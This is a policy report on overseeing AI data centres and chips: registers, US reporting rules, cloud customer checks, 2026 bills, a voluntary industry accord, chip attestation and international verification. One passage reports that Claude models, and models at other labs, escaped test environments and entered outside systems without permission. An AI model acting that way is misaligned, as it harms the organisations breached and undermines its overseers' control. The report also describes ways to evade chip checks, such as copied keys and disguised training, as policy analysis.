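Governments can know where data centres are and still lose track of the chips, which is why Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their imports. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, asked the US government in a submission to set up a registry to track large groups of chips (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tracking chips from the factory to the organisations that use them, with checks on buyers'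 identities and on the chips' locations after the sale.

Developers can also spread training over several sites, which would make large training runs harder to detect, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper also cites a broader objection from the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller. He regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing, and argues that governing it would require total control of that infrastructure, which is unrealistic. This is a good argument against monitoring every computer, but the American proposals covered only very large groups of chips. BIS estimated in 2024 that no more than 15 companies would exceed its thresholds.

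### Five ways to oversee a site

The table lists the main instruments, starting with the least intrusive.

| Instrument | What the government learns | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Register of large sites | Where they are and who owns them | Malaysia plans one that includes chip imports; a US bill lapsed |
| Reports of large training jobs | Who is training, how they protect the model and how it did in safety tests | One compulsory US survey in 2024; quarterly reports never began |
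| Know-your-customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents the chips and who owns the customer | Proposed in the US in 2024 but not finished; export rules now require some checks |
| Conditions on an operating licence | Whether the operator keeps to agreed limits | Singapore has passed a licensing law, but for energy use and outages |
| Inspection | Whether the chips and records match the reports | Only in proposals, as a check on training |

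A register is the cheapest of these measures, but its value depends on how much computing capacity a data centre must have before it has to register. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would have required owners of data centres able to do 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second to report each site's location and owner, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

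That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers, or half as many if officials count the faster 8-bit operations. The 10,000-chip site would not have appeared on the register, although it could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> training run in 290 days. To include every site that could complete such a run within a year, the threshold would have to fall to about 8,000 H100s. The register would also need to record the number of chips, which the bill did not require.

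### The reports under Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a regular reporting requirement in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

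Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or acquiring a cluster able to do more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or if it planned to do either in the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The questions would cover how the company protected its training and its weights, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The results of interest to BIS would include whether the model could help someone develop biological weapons or find software flaws to attack, and whether it could copy itself.

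The advance notice was important because 100,000 H100s can finish a 10<sup>26</sup> run in 29 days, well within a single quarter. BIS would have learned about the run, but the proposal gave it no power to approve or stop one.

BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 2024 survey showed that the government could require developers to answer questions. BIS treats the answers as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

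### Customer checks by cloud providers

A cloud provider usually knows more about its customers than a government does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed making American providers collect and share some of this information. According to the law firm Baker Botts, providers of rented computing infrastructure and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records. They would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyber attacks.

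The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule as unfinished, based on a copy from March 2025. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the proposal partly on a 2021 order about cyber attacks. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 therefore removed only part of the proposal's legal basis.

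Providers could do some of this without looking at a customer's programs. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips could do at most about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at their full theoretical speed, so the provider can rule out a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from the invoice alone. If the customer keeps the chips for a year, a run of that size becomes possible and the provider has a reason to ask what they are being used for. The invoice would not show whether the customer was training a model or running one, or what it was renting from other providers.

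The proposal also covered only foreign customers, so it would not have required providers to report any model that an American company trained on rented chips.

### Licence conditions and inspections

Licensing lets a government refuse permission as well as ask questions. Belfield suggests that developers should initially submit a risk assessment before each very large training run. Later they might need approval, as companies do for rocket launches and scientists do for some dangerous biological experiments. Governments could allow only companies that take part in the scheme to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

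A condition of a data centre's approval might forbid the operator to host a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless the developer had approval. The closest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on training abroad, which BIS never enforced. A regulator would probably hesitate to close a site that also served banks or hospitals. It could more easily enforce a condition that applied to one tenant's training run, because the operator could cut off that tenant without closing the site.

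Inspectors could count the chips and compare the operator's usage records with its reports. Belfield would begin with anonymised usage reports to auditors and add visits later, perhaps with automatic checks built into the chips. The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the 2024 survey, already allows the government to inspect premises and records when it needs information about industries important to defence, but BIS proposed to rely on written answers. An inspector who found 100,000 chips in use would still need the developer's records to learn which model they were training.

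### The bills of 2026

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. One condition is that the federal government must approve AI products before their release. Others concern jobs, electricity bills, the climate and the consent of local communities.

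The pause would apply to any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It would also apply to other sites above 20 megawatts, enough to power about 17,000 H100 chips, if they have very dense server racks or liquid cooling.

This would limit the growth of computing power without giving the government much oversight of training. Existing sites could keep running, so a company that already had 100,000 H100s could complete a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run every month of the pause. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each site's finances, energy, water, noise, wages and jobs, but the reports would not have to cover its chips, its customers or the models they trained. The department could demand documents and inspect sites, but only to check these reports and enforce the pause.

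A second proposal, from September, would regulate developers instead of sites. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules. The agency would then monitor leading models at every stage. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems.

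The newspaper described that bill as unlikely to pass, and WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the moratorium bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them first. If they lapse, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Which developers would this reach?

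There are few leading developers, which makes them easier to oversee. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. If a developer rents chips, its cloud provider can separately tell the government how many the developer used and when. But some of these companies own their data centres. Google, for example, trains models in its own, so know-your-customer checks would amount to Google reporting on itself. The government would need inspections or outside auditors to check those reports.

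American approval of data centres also would not apply to a Chinese developer that used chips in China, though export controls might limit how many chips it could get. Nor would it affect a model whose weights were already public, because anyone with suitable machines could run a copy.

### Is training still the right thing to measure?

Thresholds go out of date because developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. A model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2024 would need a quarter of that in 2026, and the 10,000-chip site could train it in 72 days without reaching the threshold.

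Officials can change a threshold, and Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to update its threshold as needed. It is less clear whether the threshold should go up or down. Belfield expects it to rise, so that the rules keep affecting only a few of the largest systems. But if governments worry about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, better training methods are a reason to lower it. The rules would then cover more and smaller developers each year, and lose much of their appeal.

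Changing the number would not help if a model's abilities came from computing power used after training. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a model can perform better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem, and that software which lets it use tools can turn a modest model into a powerful agent. In one example, an ability that would otherwise take 10<sup>26</sup> training operations might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the developer uses more computing power to run the model. 750 H100s could train such a model in about 39 days, at a site far too small to be covered by the registers proposed in the United States.

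Supporters can reply that running such a model for many users also takes a lot of chips, so a register of all advanced chips would still show who could do it. But a criminal group might need to run only a few copies, and some capable models now run on consumer hardware. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but are not enough to regulate AI by themselves.

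Ansari also examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models. Major providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. Cloud providers could therefore supervise ordinary customers' use of AI largely with tools they already have, but these tools would give little protection against a government that had stolen a model's weights.

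### Secrecy, legal power and cost

Customers may not want a government to know what they do with rented chips. Totals such as the number of chips and hours reveal much less than the questions users ask a model, so overseeing sites intrudes less on privacy than monitoring how people use AI. Detailed reports from developers are riskier, because a file describing how each leading company protects its weights would be very useful to foreign hackers, even though it was meant to help stop them. BIS described the information it wanted as extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to store it.

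The US government has stronger legal power to collect information about AI training than to forbid it. The Defense Production Act lets it collect information about industries that support national defence. BIS argued that this covered AI because makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cyber security software use it. This does not mean that BIS could use the act to forbid a training run in the US, and its proposed rule would not have done so. A government that wanted to approve training in advance would probably need a new law.

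Regulation can also favour large companies, which can more easily pay for lawyers and paperwork, but this is a weak objection to reporting requirements alone. BIS estimated that its rule would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work, which is trivial for a company that can spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run.

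The objection is more convincing for approvals and pauses. The moratorium bill would stop newcomers from building their first AI data centre and established companies from expanding. But established companies would keep the data centres they had and be protected from new competitors while the pause lasted.

### Auditing the developers instead

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary oversight of the companies that make AI models. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

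Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process.

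The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they will form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They will have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. They have not set a date for finishing the audits.

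An auditor inside a developer could learn things that a data centre inspection would not reveal. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. These incidents could have happened even if the buildings and chips had no faults. An auditor could ask why the test environment failed and whether the company had fixed it.

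However, the accord is much weaker than a licence. It creates no legal duties, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single way to test models. The companies will therefore hire their own auditors. Cloud providers do the same under FedRAMP, but FedRAMP sets the requirements and can stop recognising a poor assessor. Congress could make such audits compulsory. The draft bill described in *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, would regulate leading developers directly and give a role to independent verification organisations.

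The accord also applies only to companies that chose to sign it. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it, although both run very large clouds and develop their own models. A compulsory register would include their data centres, and might reveal a lesser-known company with enough chips to train an advanced model.

Records from data centres could also help auditors check what a developer told them. Suppose a developer reports using 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training over the past year, during which its sites had 100,000 H100s running continuously. At 40% utilisation, those chips could have done about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, more than six times as many. Most of the difference would probably be ordinary work for users, but it could hide several large training runs, so the auditor would have good reason to ask for the logs. The accord's four layers do not require a company to let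 its auditor make this comparison.

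## Can states rely on checks of each other's data centres?

Friendly states accept some of each other's security certificates, mostly for products and seldom for cloud services. States that distrust each other could probably confirm that a large, declared site holds the chips its owner reports. They cannot yet confirm what those chips have been computing, or rule out a hidden site.

### Recognition between friendly states

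Under mutual recognition, a government accepts certificates from another country's scheme without repeating the tests. The main working example in computer security is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and firewalls. A licensed laboratory tests the product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement has about 30 member countries, which do not include China or Russia. Members accept the results, so a company with a Swedish certificate for its firewall does not need a second evaluation in Japan.

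The members limit how far they trust each other. Experts from other countries periodically review each national body that issues certificates. Since 2014, recognition has covered only fairly basic levels of testing, unless the members have agreed on common requirements for the type of product being certified. A member can also refuse to recognise a certificate on national security grounds.

Mutual recognition is harder for cloud services than for products. A Common Criteria certificate applies to a fixed version of a product, while a cloud service changes constantly and depends on staff and buildings. Governments also disagree about whether to restrict who owns a provider, which technical testing cannot resolve. In 2016 the French and German cyber security agencies launched a joint cloud label, ESCloud, but France later added ownership limits to its SecNumCloud standard that Germany's C5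 criteria do not have. The same dispute also stalled the EU's own cloud certification scheme.

A government that accepts foreign certificates loses some control too. FedRAMP can stop recognising a careless assessor, but it could only complain about one that Japan had approved. Partial recognition is more realistic. Japan could accept SOC 2 evidence for overlapping ISMAP controls and test only the rest, much as FedRAMP accepts SOC 2 reports from applicants for Class A.

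### Confirming a limit on AI training

If the United States and China agreed not to allow training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, each would want to know how many chips the other had, where they were and what they were running. Host-government assurances like those the VEU programme sought would not be enough between rivals.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying such agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the danger of AI catastrophes. They divide verification into supervising the chips at known sites, making sure that new chips go only to those sites, and finding existing chips that a state has hidden. New chips are relatively easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones. Finding hidden chips is the hardest part, and the proposals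 cover it less.

Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this single test and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a state could also deliberately make a site harder to find.

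Ownership records help limit how many chips could be hidden. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. If these were all H100s at one site, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three days, but the site would need about 1.2 gigawatts of power and would be very hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s would be easier to hide and could still perform that many operations within a year.

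A lower limit on training would be harder to verify. The strictest proposal in the comparison would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could exceed that limit in 29 days, at a site that satellites would probably miss.

### Measuring what a known site does

At a declared site, inspectors could count the chips and compare serial numbers with sales records. They could also measure electricity use and network traffic to see whether the chips were training a model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 methods, programs have recognised AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy. Those tests did not involve operators trying to disguise their work.

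A program that identified training runs with 95% accuracy would still give inspectors many false alarms. If 20 of a site's 1,000 jobs were training runs and the program was equally accurate for both kinds of job, it would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 other jobs. Inspectors would need more evidence about all 68.

States could check each other's data centres partly through network records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the data that passes between a site's computers and the outside world. Its method does not require the two sides to trust the same processor, which matters if each suspects the other's chips. Inspectors could use the record to check the operator's claims, for example by rerunning a declared job and checking that the output matches. If 5% of the declared jobs were false and inspectors reran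 100 at random, they would have less than a 1% chance of missing every false one.

### How a chip can sign a report

The chips themselves can also provide evidence, through a process called attestation. Nvidia's newest chips already do this for its Fleet Intelligence service, which helps owners to monitor their machines. In general, attestation works like this:

1. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret key in the chip. A matching public key can check the chip's signatures but cannot create them.
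2. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware (its basic control software) that the maker has signed.
3. A checking server sends the chip a random number, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
4. The chip measures its firmware and settings, adds the random number and signs the result with its secret key.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key and compares the measurements with the values the maker expects.

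If both match, an outsider knows that a genuine chip with approved firmware has just replied. Nvidia itself runs the checking service for Fleet Intelligence and tests each chip daily or on demand. The service supports attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the 10,000 older H100s at the Malaysian site could send monitoring data but not signed reports.

The time a chip takes to reply also limits how far away it can be. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia's tool combines attestation with network delays to estimate which country a chip is in. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request and receives the chip's reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen,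 about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

This holds only while the key stays secret. If smugglers copied the key from a chip, they could leave a cheap computer in Johor to respond in its place and send the chip to China.

### How mature are these methods?

Attestation shows which chip replied and what firmware it had, but not what it was computing. The table shows how ready several methods are, according to Ansari's survey.

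| What a state wants to confirm | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared site holds 10,000 chips | Inspectors count them | Usable now | Hidden sites elsewhere |
| A chip is in the declared country | Timed, signed replies | Needs engineering work | Copied keys |
| The chips are not training a model | Power and activity patterns | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Disguised work |
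| A training run stayed below the limit | A tamper-resistant counter in each chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| A developer trained a model as it declared | Saved training records that inspectors can partly replay | Needs research | Not yet provably secure or practical for the largest runs |

Chips such as the H100 already count their operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions of such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, developers may need far fewer chips to train a dangerous model.

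An earlier survey, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), reached similar conclusions about tampering. It drew on a 2024 workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, and called for more research on protecting chips against attackers as capable as states and on keeping owners' information private.

The technology has advanced in at least one respect since the April survey, when Ansari wrote that the protected mode behind attestation did not yet work across several AI chips at once. At CC Summit (2026), a June conference, Nvidia was due to present a version that treats a whole rack of Vera Rubin chips as one trusted system. Each rack has 72 chips, so a training run on 10,000 chips would still involve about 139 racks.

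### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring checks on the location of exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the Act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not passed this one by 5 December.

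The June version of the bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data centre chips sent abroad. The department could accept periodic audits, statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, timed replies like those described above, or another method that gives similar confidence, so the mechanism need not be a tracking device. This version does not direct the department to require off-switches, or hardware changes for checking location. Congress had not yet published the final text, but according to Eastland's sources, the bill has changed little in the final negotiations.

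Operators could prepare for periodic audits because, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, "periodic" visits need not be unannounced. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound. An operator that had sold 1,000 chips could borrow replacements for the day of the visit. Commerce Department regulations could prevent this by requiring surprise visits and serial number checks.

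Chip makers have said different things in public and in private about whether tracking is practical. Their trade association, SIA, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that it could meet them. Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing.

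Nvidia's later decisions support Foster's account. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia also plans physical inspections and that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million worldwide, and Nvidia has not said what will happen to companies that refuse.

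The act would make smuggling harder, but it would do little to verify an agreement on training. A chip in Johor would pass a location check even if a Chinese company was renting it to train a model. The June text also exempts chips in the United States, so China could not use the system to check American sites.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Proposals for mutual checks often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Under its safeguards, states declare their nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the states' records with what they find. Belfield proposes a similar International AI Agency that would certify each country's AI rules, and a ban on exporting advanced chips to any country without certified rules.

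Some nuclear inspection methods would work well for data centres. Large data centres, like nuclear plants, are expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors can count chips as they count fuel rods, and a registry could track each chip from manufacture to disposal. The number of sites would be manageable if only large data centres were covered. The IAEA oversees about 1,300 facilities and other locations. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten was 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly enough power for 100 H100s.

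The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker for what happens inside a site. Turning reactor fuel into a bomb requires special plants and leaves physical traces, whereas an operator can switch a chip to training a model by loading another program. Ordinary businesses also use the same chips, so inspectors could not treat a large order as suspicious in itself. Chips give off no radiation that a border guard could detect. If a state had already trained a forbidden model, inspectors could seize every chip at the site without recovering copies of its weights.

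Nuclear limits also last longer than limits on computing power. For decades the IAEA has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. If the computing power needed for a given AI ability halved every year, as assumed earlier, a run that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 6,250 in four years. A data centre of that size would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Belfield thinks building the institutions could take years or decades.

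### Secrecy, security and sovereignty

A developer may fear that inspectors will learn its training methods or its customers' secrets, but verification can reveal less than a full inspection would. Belfield describes a system that sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with other work cannot answer in time, so the auditor learns only whether the chip was in use. To check a training run in more detail, both sides could agree on a neutral group of computers, replay parts of the run there and release only the verdict. More detailed checks still leave less of the work secret.

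Built-in checks could also create security risks. A registry of every chip's location would help spies or saboteurs, and a hidden flaw in the reporting system might let them into the chips. Nvidia says its monitoring program can only read data, and it has published the source code for others to examine, but customers still cannot see everything inside the chip.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari argues that such a system only needs to ensure that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find, because a government could take apart and alter a few chips but could hardly do this to thousands. This argument is convincing for chips that a state buys from abroad, but weaker for chips it makes itself, because the state could build in a flaw during manufacture and give every chip a false but valid signature.

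Sovereignty is the hardest objection to answer. A country that depends on American chips would be reluctant to let the American government, or a company under American law, decide whether those chips may run. The IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off their reactors. A system that only reported on chips would be easier to accept than one that could disable them. Some researchers suggest that blocking a training run should require most or all of a group of governments to agree. Access to advanced chips could persuade smaller countries to join.

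China would have less reason to accept that bargain because it makes its own chips. It would also have no reason to believe reports signed by Nvidia's chips and checked by Nvidia's servers, and the United States would have the same doubts about Chinese chips. An agreement between them would probably need to place inspectors, and measuring equipment that both sides had examined, in both American and Chinese data centres.
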